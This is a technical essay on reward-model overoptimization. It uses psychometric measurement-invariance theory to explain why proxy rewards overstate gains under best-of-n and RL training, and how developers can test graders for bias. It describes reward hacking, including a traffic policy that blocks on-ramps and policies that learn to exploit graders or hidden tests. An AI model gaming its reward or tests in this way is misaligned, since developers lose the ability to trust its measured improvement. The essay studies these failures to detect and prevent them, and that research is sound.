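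The ideal KL-penalized policy inflates rewards differently from best-of-n. Since exp(x/β) equals exp(t/β)·exp(e/β), the policy reweights quality and error separately. In the normal example, the two stay independent and keep their original variances, while their means move to 0.6/β and 0.4/β. At β = 0.566, the mean reward is 1.77, with 1.06 from quality and 0.71 from error, the same as for best-of-16. But the correlation between reward and quality is still 0.77, and the slope of reward on quality is still 1, so rewards are 0.71 too high on average at every level of quality.

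Corollary 10 allows for this. It gives the conditions required for every possible selection on the reward to preserve strong invariance, and Meredith points out that some of the equations may still hold after a particular selection. The correlation between reward and quality is therefore a poor way for a developer to detect that the reward overstates improvement. The correlation would fall sharply under best-of-16 and not at all under the ideal KL-penalized policy, although the reward overstates the improvement by 0.71 in both cases.

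### Millsap's conflict between the two invariances

In human testing, prediction invariance usually concerns an outside criterion such as college grades. Many psychologists have concluded that a test is unbiased if one regression line predicts grades from test scores equally well for two groups. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, attribute this conclusion to two mistakes. The first is treating the criterion as the ability itself, and the second is assuming that two groups with the same regression of grades on scores also have the same regression of scores on grades. The best-of-16 winners show that the second assumption is wrong. The regression of quality on reward has a slope of 0.6 in both groups, but the regression of reward on quality has a slope of 1 in one group and about 0.5 in the other.

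In the 1990s, the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed that in a model with one common factor, measurement invariance and prediction invariance conflict when the groups differ in their average level of the factor, except in a few special cases. As Borsboom (2006) points out in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, if two groups differ in their latent means and the test has prediction invariance, it must have measurement bias. The winners are better on average than the reference policy's responses, and the reward predicts quality identically in both groups. Millsap's result therefore implies, even without the arithmetic above, that the reward measures the two groups differently.

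The reason for the conflict is visible in a formula that psychometricians name after Truman Kelley. In a group with mean true score μ and reliability ρ, whose errors average zero, the expected true score of someone with observed score x is

μ(1 − ρ) + ρx

The estimate of a person's true score lies between their observed score and their group's mean, and is closer to the mean when the test is noisier. If two groups take an equally reliable test and one has a higher mean, its members have a higher expected true score at every observed score. This gap disappears only if the test has no error or the groups have equal means. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) derives the same gap for a factor model and illustrates it with a ten-item resilience questionnaire. The more educated respondents were 0.34 standard deviations more resilient on average, and their scores were somewhat less reliable.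 At most scores, they had higher expected resilience than less educated respondents with the same score. Above 32.8 out of 40 the order reversed, because the lower reliability of the more educated group's scores pulled its high estimates further towards the mean.

A developer can get better responses by selecting them with a reward model or by using a better language model, and it is useful to compare the two. Suppose a better language model's unselected responses have an average quality of 1.06, the same as the best-of-16 winners, and the original spread of quality and error.

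| Quantity | Reference policy | Best-of-16 winners | Better model, unselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Mean reward | 0 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| Mean reward at quality 1 | 1 | 1.71 | 1 |
| Mean quality at reward 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.62 |

The reward is measurement invariant between the reference policy and the better model, but not prediction invariant. Between the reference policy and the winners, it is prediction invariant but not measurement invariant. A reward of 2 therefore predicts higher quality for a response from the better model than for a winner, although the two groups are equally good on average. If the developer used the winners' mean reward, 1.77, as μ in Kelley's formula, the estimate for a winner with a reward of 2 would be 1.91 instead of the correct 1.2, because the winners' errors don't average zero.

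Millsap also gave a rule about direction in *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998). Olivera Aguilar's *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (2010) explains that when factorial invariance holds and the regression slopes are equal, the group with the higher factor mean must also have the higher regression intercept. The better model fits this rule, with an intercept of 0.42 against 0 for the reference policy. The winners do not, because they have a higher mean but an intercept of 0. Someone who checked only prediction might mistake the better model's 0.42 gap for bias, although noise in the reward produces all of it.

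Noise has a similar effect in admissions testing. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) examined measurement and prediction invariance in SAT data from 176 American colleges. Nearly a quarter of the statistically significant differences in prediction intercepts between ethnic groups lost significance once the researchers accounted for measurement error in the predictors. They also found measurement bias. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the mathematics test than White students with the same standing on the common factor.

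Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists should define test bias by measurement invariance. One of their reasons is that fairness requires equal chances for people of equal ability, whatever their group. That reason doesn't carry over to best-of-n selection, because a developer owes no fairness to responses. Another reason is that prediction invariance depends on an arbitrary choice of criterion and of when to measure it. This objection loses its force under pure reweighting, because prediction invariance then holds for every property of the response.

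The type of invariance a developer needs depends on how they use the reward. To choose between two responses to the same prompt, they only need the response with the higher reward to have the higher expected quality, and this remains true after selection. Comparing a policy's average reward before and after optimization requires measurement invariance. In the example, average reward rises by 1.77 while quality rises by 1.06. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward for both groups wouldn't reveal the problem, because the points would scatter around a single line. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded more generally that studies using only observed measures usually cannot establish whether measurement bias is present.

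### Pooling easy and hard prompts

Kelley's formula also applies to prompts, because the responses to each prompt form a group. Suppose responses average 1 in quality on an easy prompt and 0 on a hard one. Suppose also that the reward model's zero point is the same for both prompts, which comparisons don't guarantee. The expected quality of a response with a reward of 2 is then 1.6 on the easy prompt and 1.2 on the hard one.

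Best-of-16 changes neither figure, but it changes the mix of prompts among responses with a reward of 2. In a pool with equal numbers of reference responses to the two prompts, 18% of the responses with that reward answer the hard prompt, and their average quality across both prompts is 1.53. In a pool of best-of-16 winners, 68% of the responses with that reward answer the hard prompt, because a reward of 2 is ordinary for a winner on the hard prompt and low for a winner on the easy one. The average quality at that reward drops to 1.33. An analyst who pooled the prompts would see prediction invariance fail, although it holds exactly within each prompt.

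Borsboom and colleagues prove a related result about fixed cut-offs. When a test is measurement invariant and two groups differ only in their average ability, a larger share of those who pass are truly suitable in the abler group. They describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds inside every subgroup fails for the whole. If a developer who is filtering training data keeps every response with a reward above 1.5 and wants a quality of at least 1, 88% of the accepted responses to the easy prompt are good enough, but only 61% of those to the hard prompt are. The reward model scores equally good responses to the two prompts alike, but fewer of the responses to the hard prompt are good.

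### A shortfall or a downturn

Gao and colleagues derived a rule for regressional Goodhart (equation 1 in their paper) that is Kelley's formula with gold reward as the true score. They prove that it remains a close approximation for non-normal noise that always lies within narrow bounds. For best-of-n in the example, the rule gives the following averages.

| n | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | Shortfall |
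|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 2.56 | 1.71 |

The shortfall grows without limit, but gold reward never turns down, so a downturn must have another cause.

Prediction invariance narrows down what that cause can be. Let m(x) be the average gold reward of the reference policy's responses with proxy reward x. Under pure selection, m(x) stays the same at every n, and the winners' average gold reward is the average of m over their proxy rewards. Raising n raises those proxy rewards. If m never falls as x rises, the winners' average gold reward can't fall either. The same argument applies to the ideal KL-penalized policy as β decreases. So if gold reward declines under pure selection, m must decline somewhere in the range of proxy rewards that the winners reach. This means the reference policy was already producing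 responses with high proxy reward and low gold reward, but too rarely to affect its average.

Such responses can matter even when they are very rare. Suppose that, in the normal example, one response in 10,000 is instead nonsense with a proxy reward of 5 and a gold reward of −3.

| n | Chance that nonsense wins | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.77 | 1.05 |
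| 400 | 4% | 3.05 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.41 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 4.58 | −1.05 |

This is overoptimization, and gold reward peaks near n = 400. Prediction invariance still holds throughout, because a response with a proxy reward of 5 was almost certainly nonsense even before selection. Heavy-tailed error can also bend m downwards, even when the error is independent of quality.

In principle, then, a developer can forecast the downturn from the reference policy alone. Draw N responses to a prompt, obtain both rewards for each, and rank them from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. The response at rank i is the best of n randomly chosen responses with probability

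C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the gold rewards by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the average gold reward at every n up to N. Gao and colleagues used an unbiased estimator of this kind to get results for all the smaller values of n from one large set of samples.

Forecasting beyond N is much harder. More than 99% of best-of-1,000 winners come from the top 0.5% of the reference policy's responses, and a sample of 200 contains one such response on average. In the example, nonsense responses have pulled gold reward below its peak by n = 1,000, yet a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of them. A developer who fitted a straight line to a sample without them would predict that gold reward rises steadily up to any n.

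The claim that the problem must already be present in the reference policy's upper tail is also weaker than it sounds, because most language models give some probability, however small, to almost any text. The tail therefore includes strings that would not appear in a billion samples but that training might still reach by gradually changing the weights.

### A reward model kept out of the selection

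A developer can also score the winners with a second reward model that played no part in choosing them, like the fifth exam paper that the university marked later. Let the second model's reward be

X′ = T + E′

with the same variances of 0.6 and 0.4. Meredith's Theorem 1 gives the condition for X′ to be invariant under selection on X: the two rewards must be independent among responses of equal quality. At a given quality, X varies only because of E and X′ only because of E′, so the condition is that the two errors be independent at every level of quality.

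If the condition of Theorem 2 holds, X′ has the same relationship to quality among the winners as it had before selection. The best-of-16 winners average 1.77 on the first model and 1.06 on the second, and 1.06 is also their true average quality. The 0.71 difference is the part of the first model's gain that came from error.

Two reward models that learned from similar comparisons are likely to share some errors. Suppose the errors correlate at 0.5. The second model's error among the winners then averages half of the first model's, or 0.35, and the second model gives them an average of 1.41. It overstates the improvement by a third, where the first overstated it by two thirds. For a correlation c between the errors, the bias in the second model's average is

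c · (1 − reliability) · (gain in the first reward)

so it grows with optimization pressure and reaches 0.65 at n = 1,000. A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. In the equation with helpfulness and excess length, two reward models with the same weight on length and otherwise independent errors have total errors that correlate at 0.56.

A developer can't tell from the two sets of rewards how much error the models share. Among the reference policy's responses, the rewards correlate at 0.6 if the models' errors are independent and at 0.8 if the errors correlate at 0.5. But two models with independent errors and reliabilities of 0.8 would also correlate at 0.8, and then the 1.41 would be the winners' true average quality. Scoring the winners doesn't distinguish these cases, because under normal distributions the second model's average is always the first model's average multiplied by the models'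 original correlation, whatever produced that correlation. To tell shared error from quality, the developer needs gold labels or another measure whose errors are known to be separate from the models' errors.

Rare responses are a problem here too. Two reward models could make nearly independent errors on ordinary responses and still both give high rewards to the same kind of nonsense.

The second model also stops being an independent check if the developer selects with it. If the two models' errors are independent, choosing the best of 16 by their average reward raises the winners' quality from 1.06 to 1.18. But both models then overestimate that quality by 0.40, and the developer would need a third model to detect this.

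## Where learned reward models depart from the theory's assumptions

The forecasts in the last section came from an example that assumed normally distributed error, a reward function fixed from the start, and a developer who only chose among responses the reference policy had already written. Real reward models and training runs can violate all of these assumptions, and each violation makes a different part of the forecasts unreliable.

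### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy right tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in x. Financial returns are an example. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. If error has a heavy tail and quality doesn't, a very high reward mostly indicates a very large error.

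Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. Such a policy can be built by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, which increases the average reward by about c or more. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so this bound falls towards zero as t rises. Nearly all responses stay the same, and average quality hardly changes.

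The table uses the earlier example, in which quality has variance 0.6 and error has variance 0.4. The second row replaces the normal error with error from a heavy-tailed Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, keeping the variance at 0.4.

| Error | Mean quality at reward 3 | Mean quality at reward 10 | Highest mean reward at a KL of 0.06 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.8 | 6.0 | 0.35 |
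| Student t | 1.2 | 0.25 | No limit |

A reward of 10 practically never occurs when the error is normal, but about one response in 18,000 has a reward that high when the error follows the t-distribution. A policy can then reach a mean reward of 300 at a KL of about 0.06 by producing responses with rewards above 100,000 only 0.2% of the time.

Prediction invariance still holds, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the error. Kelley's formula fails, because quality no longer rises linearly with reward. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives how best-of-n behaves when quality has an upper limit and error is independent of quality. As n grows, average quality approaches that limit if the error is normal, plateaus if it is Laplace (with exactly exponential tails), and eventually returns to its level before selection if it is heavy-tailed. In the paper's simulations up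 to n = 512, t-distributed error with six or fewer degrees of freedom always produced a downturn. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, so a developer who stopped there would miss the eventual fall that the same theorem implies.

Penalizing a Rényi divergence instead of KL would help, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Rényi divergences include KL as a limiting case, and those of higher order penalize a policy more for making a rare response common. The researchers prove that limiting such a divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. For the policy above with a mean reward of 300, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 25 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.06 nats.

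Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that reward models have light tails. They scored 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the rewards were roughly normally distributed, though results for random strings of tokens were less clear. The evidence is limited because they measured rewards rather than errors and used small models from 2023. If the tails are light, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises quality indefinitely when error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. They think gold reward fell because error depends on quality.

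Their example shows that even a slight dependence between error and quality can make selection fail. Quality is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, and exactly zero for all others. The reward is therefore unbiased at every level of quality. But only mediocre responses have errors that can raise their reward, so the highest rewards go to them, and average quality returns to zero under strong selection. This reward satisfies Meredith's requirement on means but violates the one on unique variances.

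*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for right and wrong answers whose rewards are both normal. If right answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, but wrong answers have the wider spread, σ_w > σ_c, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Suppose the scores of right answers average one point higher than those of wrong answers and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, the formula gives an n of about 260. If it is 1.2, n is about 270,000. The formula is only approximate, but it shows that forecasts from ordinary responses are fragile, because an error of 0.1 in estimating a standard deviation can change n about a thousandfold.

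### A scale that depends on its training data

The algebra paper in the university's exam had a loading of 8 among both applicants and admitted students, because the loading was a property of the paper. A reward model's scale, however, also depends on which responses its developers happened to compare.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula can depend on which policy supplied the data, even when the data is unlimited. The fitted reward reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular response. So if no reward fits the preferences perfectly, some other policy with the same possible responses would have produced a different reward.

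Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. B and C are the same essay, except that C contains an obvious mistake, so annotators prefer B to C 95% of the time. A is a different essay, harder to compare with either, and annotators prefer it to each of them 60% of the time. If the data contain all three equally often, A's average win rate is 57% and B's is 62% (counting a response against itself as half a win), so B gets the higher reward even though annotators prefer A to B. If C makes up 10% of the data and A and B 45% each, A's win rate is 55.5% and B's is 50%, so A gets the higher reward.

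Even with perfect annotators, the gaps between rewards depend on how developers collected the preference data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies comparisons in which the better response is the best of N draws. When the other response is an independent draw, the fitted reward for a response at percentile u is (N − 1)·log u plus a constant. This reward always ranks responses correctly, but the gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.6 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16, and a KL-penalized policy is sensitive to the size of these gaps. A developer who retrains the reward model halfway through a project is therefore using a different test with a different scale, and a rise in average reward across the change is weak evidence of improvement.

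*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this dependence to explain overoptimization as covariate shift under misspecification. The policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on, and the model isn't flexible enough to be accurate everywhere. Suppose people value excess length L at 0.5·L − 0.1·L², so that they like a little padding and dislike a lot, while the reward model can only learn a straight line. The least-squares line has a slope of 0.5 on the reference policy's responses, where L has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but a slope of −0.3 on a trained policy's responses, where L has mean 4 and the same standard deviation. More comparisons from the reference policy would only make the estimate of the 0.5 slope more precise.

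Their remedy reuses the old comparisons. It multiplies each pair's contribution to the training loss by how much more probable the two responses are under the current policy than under the reference policy:

weight = π(y₁)·π(y₂) / [π_ref(y₁)·π_ref(y₂)]

With enough data, the refitted reward is the best one available for the current policy's responses. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues refit it once or twice during training, each time also moving the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, a gold reward model scored 73.6% of the resulting summaries above the reference summaries, compared with 62.9% under ordinary PPO. On a chatbot task, the same model gained only about three points.

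It isn't clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%, but PPO with only the new KL reference won 67.5%. The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly. A pair a million times more probable under the new policy counted at most 1.4% more. These language-model results therefore barely test the theory of covariate shift, though it may well be right.

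The flattening is reasonable because reweighting of this kind needs roughly exp(KL) samples, as Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. A pair contains two responses, so its KL is twice that of one response. A policy 10 nats from the reference would therefore need about e²⁰, or 485 million, comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues generated 278,496 pairs, enough for a policy about 6 nats from the reference.

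Psychometricians' corrections for range restriction also use data from one group to draw conclusions about another, but in the opposite direction. They use the selected group to adjust an estimate of how well an exam works in the parent population. Importance weighting starts with the reference policy's responses and changes the reward model itself to suit the optimized policy's. Both methods assume that something stays the same across the groups. For the psychometric correction it is the regression on the selection variable, and for importance weighting it is people's preferences between two given texts. The psychometric correction also assumes that the regression is a straight line, which lets it extrapolate from a hundred students, but it can be wrong where the true relationship curves. Importance weighting makes no assumption about shape, so it can't correct for a region where it has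 no examples.

### Selection and intervention

All the results on prediction invariance relied on a weight that depends only on the reward. With such a weight, selection doesn't change the odds between two responses to the same prompt that have the same reward. For example, if the reference policy gives a concise answer three times as often as a padded one with the same reward, the concise answer also wins best-of-n three times as often.

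Reinforcement learning lacks this property in practice, although its ideal end point has it. Each training step changes weights that the network uses for every response, so a step that makes one padded answer more probable probably does the same for other padded answers, including ones with lower rewards and ones to other prompts. After many steps, the odds between the concise and the padded answer could have any value, and the cancellation that preserved prediction invariance then fails. A developer with access to both policies can check the odds by computing the probabilities.

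This makes training an intervention rather than a selection. A university that admits pupils with high marks selects among pupils as they are, but a school that drills its pupils until their marks rise changes them, so the previous correlation between marks and ability doesn't show what the drilling taught. In the earlier equation, r = 0.6·H + 0.6·L + e, where H is helpfulness and L is excess length, responses selected for a reward of 2 average 1.2 on both H and L. A policy trained to gain the same two points could do so by padding alone, which raises L by 3.3 and leaves H at 0, or by only becoming more helpful, which raises H by 3.3. The correlations among the reference policy's responses are the same in all three cases, so a developer can't use them to predict which will happen.

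The length experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests how large the difference can be. If PPO had reached its ideal end point, and reward and length were jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, a share of 1 − ρ² of the reward gain should have remained among responses of equal length. The correlations they found imply a share of between 48% and 70%, but only 2% remained. The calculation is rough, but the normal approximation is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

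Technically, every trained policy is still a reweighting of the reference policy, because the reference policy gives every text a nonzero probability. Ackermann and colleagues use this fact to justify their weights. But the weights in such a reweighting depend on the text and not just on its reward, and they can be extremely large. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with high rewards, and Llama's log-probability for the highest-scoring one they found was about −1,340, so one would expect to draw about 10⁵⁸² responses before seeing it once. If a parent population contains a text only in this technical sense, it offers no evidence about how the reward model behaves on that text.

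Under intervention, the harm from a given error also depends on how the optimizer moves. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that policy-gradient training can stall near a bad response whose reward is above the policy's current average but below the best response's. In best-of-n with a large n, the same response would lose to the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares optimizers in a small model where every quantity can be computed exactly. One proxy overrates two bad outputs that are rare at first. Best-of-n raised true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 and then drove it towards 0.10, while an optimizer that could adjust only one parameter ended at 0.60 because it couldn't concentrate on the rare outputs. A second proxy has the same maximum error, but on a common output, and with it the one-parameter optimizer's true reward fell to 0.04 on a small budget.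 The damage from the largest error therefore depends on whether the optimizer can reach it as well as on its size.

### An optimizer that looks for errors

Intervention does not necessarily break measurement invariance. An intervention produced the better language model in the last section, and the reward model measured its responses the same way as the old ones. But that model improved for reasons unrelated to this reward model, whereas a policy trained on the reward changes in response to the reward model's scores.

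As before, the reward X is the sum of quality T and error E. Training keeps changes that raise X, and a point of E raises X as much as a point of T. Early on, there may be many easy ways to improve quality, but once those run out, the changes that still raise the reward increasingly do so by raising E. The variable V records whether a response came from the reference policy or the trained one. Local independence requires that V carry no information about the reward among responses of equal quality. But training favors every change that raises the reward at equal quality, so V does carry information, and it carries more the better the optimizer works. In human testing, examiners can try to remove the sources of such bias one at a time, whereas training a policy against a reward model keeps producing them. This doesn't require the policy to intend to please its grader, though some policies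 do learn to do that.

A second reward model is also a less reliable check on training than on best-of-n, because training may find a new kind of response that both models misjudge.

How easily an optimizer finds large errors is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Kwa and colleagues searched for a thousand iterations and found no enormous rewards. A policy that produced their highest-reward text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. However, they tried only one search method on one reward model, and the text was so improbable that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce it. Ordinary training is more likely to find fluent responses with moderate errors.

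### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tried to limit the damage while assuming only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ among the reference policy's outputs. They made no further assumptions about how error behaves. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes under normal human driving. A policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely but the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

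Their bound follows from splitting the true reward in two. With both rewards on scales of mean 0 and standard deviation 1,

true reward = ρ·(proxy reward) + √(1 − ρ²)·(rest)

where the rest is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The new policy's average on the first part is known. Its average on the rest could be terrible, but only as terrible as its distance from the reference policy allows. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this distance by the χ² divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the probability ratio between the two policies, minus 1. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived the worst case. If the proxy has risen by G standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least

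ρG − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − G²)

In the running example ρ is 0.77, and for best-of-n the χ² divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. At n = 16 the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.08 standard deviations in quality, while the actual improvement is 1.37, and at n = 19 it no longer guarantees any improvement. For a trained policy 10 nats from the reference, χ² is at least 22,000, and the proxy would have to rise by 94 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The bound is this pessimistic because it assumes so little. A correlation measured on the reference policy's outputs is compatible with almost any behavior on outputs that policy rarely produces, and Liu and colleagues point out that it imposes no constraint on outputs the policy never produces.

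The bound has been more useful as a guide to training. Laidlaw and colleagues penalized χ² divergence instead of KL in five environments where unpenalized training on the proxy had pushed true reward below the reference policy's. For language models, the choice of penalty made little difference. True reward, measured by a larger reward model, started at 16.37. It fell to 9.16 with no penalty, but rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. The KL penalty thus also prevented the collapse, although it carries no comparable guarantee.

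### Naming the condition that failed

None of these results contradicts Meredith's theorems, because each failure above breaks a condition that the theorems state: equal unique variances, a weight that depends only on the selection variable, or local independence. Knowing which condition failed is useful because each calls for different measurements and repairs.

If gold reward has fallen during optimization, a developer could have people label responses with equal proxy reward from the reference policy and the optimized policy. If the two sets are equally good, the optimizer has only reweighted responses by reward. The reference policy's high-scoring responses were already bad, and stopping earlier or using a smaller n will help. If the optimized policy's responses are worse at the same proxy reward, training has changed what produces a high score. Collecting new comparisons on those responses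 is then more promising, because reweighting the reference policy's responses by reward cannot reproduce the change. A plot of gold reward against KL shows the same decline in both cases.

The reply is weaker as a defense of forecasting. After a reward model fails, the failure can nearly always be described as a violation of local independence, so that description doesn't help predict which models will fail or when. To forecast the KL at which a reward model will fail, a developer would need to know how badly responses that don't exist yet will violate each condition, and the theorems don't provide that information. The matched comparison can also become impractical after heavy optimization, because the trained policy's rewards may be so high that the reference policy has almost no responses to match them.

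## Tests for invariance and how to run them on a reward model

A developer who can't predict how badly each condition will fail can still check the conditions once optimized responses exist. Psychometricians run such checks when comparing countries, sexes or age groups. The methods require several indicators of one construct, so suppose four automated graders each mark every response out of 100. For the reference policy's responses, each grader's marks follow the equation for the exam papers, x = 50 + 8z + u, where z is now the quality of the response and u has a standard deviation of 6.

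### Four steps of equality

The usual procedure is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. An analyst specifies which indicators measure which factor, fits this model to all the groups at once, and then constrains more of its parameters to be equal across groups at each step. If the fit gets much worse at some step, the parameters newly constrained at that step probably differ between the groups.

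| Step | What must be equal across groups | Example of a failure after training |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators measure which factor | Two graders start to follow length, which forms a second factor |
| Metric | Also the loadings | One grader stops separating good responses from very good ones |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | One grader gives trained responses 5 extra marks at equal quality |
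| Strict | Also the unique variances | One grader's marks become more erratic |

The scalar step corresponds to Meredith's strong invariance. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) explains which comparisons between groups each step permits. The configural step alone permits none, the metric step permits comparisons of covariances and regression slopes, and the scalar step permits comparisons of average quality. Most researchers skip the strict step because comparing averages doesn't require it. Developers who use best-of-n have more reason to run it, because picking the highest score favors the responses that graders mark most erratically.

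Analysts measure fit with a chi-square statistic, which grows as the observed means and covariances move further from those the model implies. For a violation of a given size, the expected rise in chi-square is proportional to the number of cases, so with a large enough sample the test will reject equality over a trivial difference. In *Psychometric validation and measurement invariance of the Health-Promoting Lifestyle Profile II*, a study of Honduran students, setting the loadings equal for men and women raised chi-square by 930, and a rise of about 63 would have been statistically significant.

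Many researchers therefore rely on the comparative fit index:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here df is the model's degrees of freedom, and χ²₀ and df₀ belong to a baseline model in which no indicators are correlated. Under a common rule, a step passes if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. Some researchers also require the RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, to rise by less than 0.015. In the Honduran study, the CFI fell by 0.001, so the loadings passed. *More than just noise* compares attentive with careless survey respondents. Equating their loadings lowered the CFI by 0.001, but equating their intercepts lowered it by 0.020, which is consistent with careless respondents tending to agree with any statement in a survey.

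Unlike the chi-square test, the CFI rule can miss a shift that matters even in a very large sample. If one of the four graders shifts its intercept by d standard deviations of its marks, the CFI falls by roughly 0.26·d² when the groups are of equal size, however many responses they contain. The rule therefore doesn't flag a shift of 1.9 marks. With 50,000 responses in each group, the chi-square test would nearly always reject invariance over a shift of 0.2 marks. A developer can generate almost any number of responses, so it makes more sense to estimate the shift in marks, with a confidence interval, and decide whether a shift of that size matters.

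A small change in fit is also weak evidence of invariance if the configural model fits poorly. In *More than just noise*, that model had a CFI of 0.878, below the 0.90 that *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* treats as minimally acceptable. *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (2016) criticizes the factor-analytic tradition for neglecting this kind of model testing.

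### Checking one rubric line at a time

Many rubrics consist of yes-or-no lines. For example, one line in a ten-line rubric might be "The response explains its technical terms." Test developers have separate methods for such items. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it behaves differently in two groups whose members are matched on the construct. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which began in medical statistics, matches cases on their total score.

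| Lines passed in total | Reference responses that pass this line | Trained responses that pass this line | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 70 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 2.25 |

At each total k, let a trained responses pass the line and b fail it, let c reference responses pass and d fail, and let T be the number of responses at that total. The combined odds ratio is

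Σ(a·d/T) / Σ(b·c/T)

which is 2.25 here. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service, which runs many American admissions tests, regards a ratio above about 1.9 as large.

Item response theory replaces the total score with a latent variable. In a common version, the probability that a response of quality z passes a line is

P(pass | z) = 1 / [1 + exp(−a(z − b))]

where b is the line's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the line separates better responses from worse ones. The analyst fits the model with a and b equal in both groups, lets them differ for one line, and tests whether the fit improves. A difference in b makes the line easier for one group at every level of quality. If a differs, the line can favor trained responses at low quality and reference responses at high quality. The Mantel-Haenszel method may miss this pattern, because opposite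 effects can cancel when it combines the score levels.

A third approach, the MIMIC model (multiple indicators, multiple causes), adds the group directly to the equation for each indicator:

x = α + λz + βg + u

where g is 0 for reference responses and 1 for trained ones. A nonzero β means the indicator's average differs between groups after allowing for quality. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this model needs fewer cases than the four-step procedure, but its standard form assumes equal loadings. A developer could replace g with KL divergence from the reference policy and avoid cutting a training run into arbitrary groups.

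If a developer uses best-of-n to select responses by their rubric total and then matches on the same total, the odds ratio for a given prompt will be 1 for every line, apart from sampling error, however large n is. This is another case of prediction invariance, with the rubric total as the score. The developer needs to match on something that wasn't used to select the responses.

### Anchors and partial invariance

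Matching on a total score also assumes that the total is mostly unbiased. If padding helps a response pass eight of ten lines, trained responses will have lower quality than the reference responses they are matched with, and the two unaffected lines will seem to have become harder. Analysts therefore match on anchors, which are items they already know to be unbiased.

The data can't identify the anchors without an assumption of this kind. *Metric Measurement Invariance of Latent Variables* (Klößner and Klopp, 2017) shows that an analyst can usually find only sets of indicators whose loadings changed in the same proportion, and can't tell from the data which set stayed constant. Reward modelling may have an advantage over human testing because a program can check some rubric lines, such as whether code passes hidden tests. That line is a good anchor only if passing the tests reflects the same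 quality as the other lines and the policy hasn't learned to exploit the tests.

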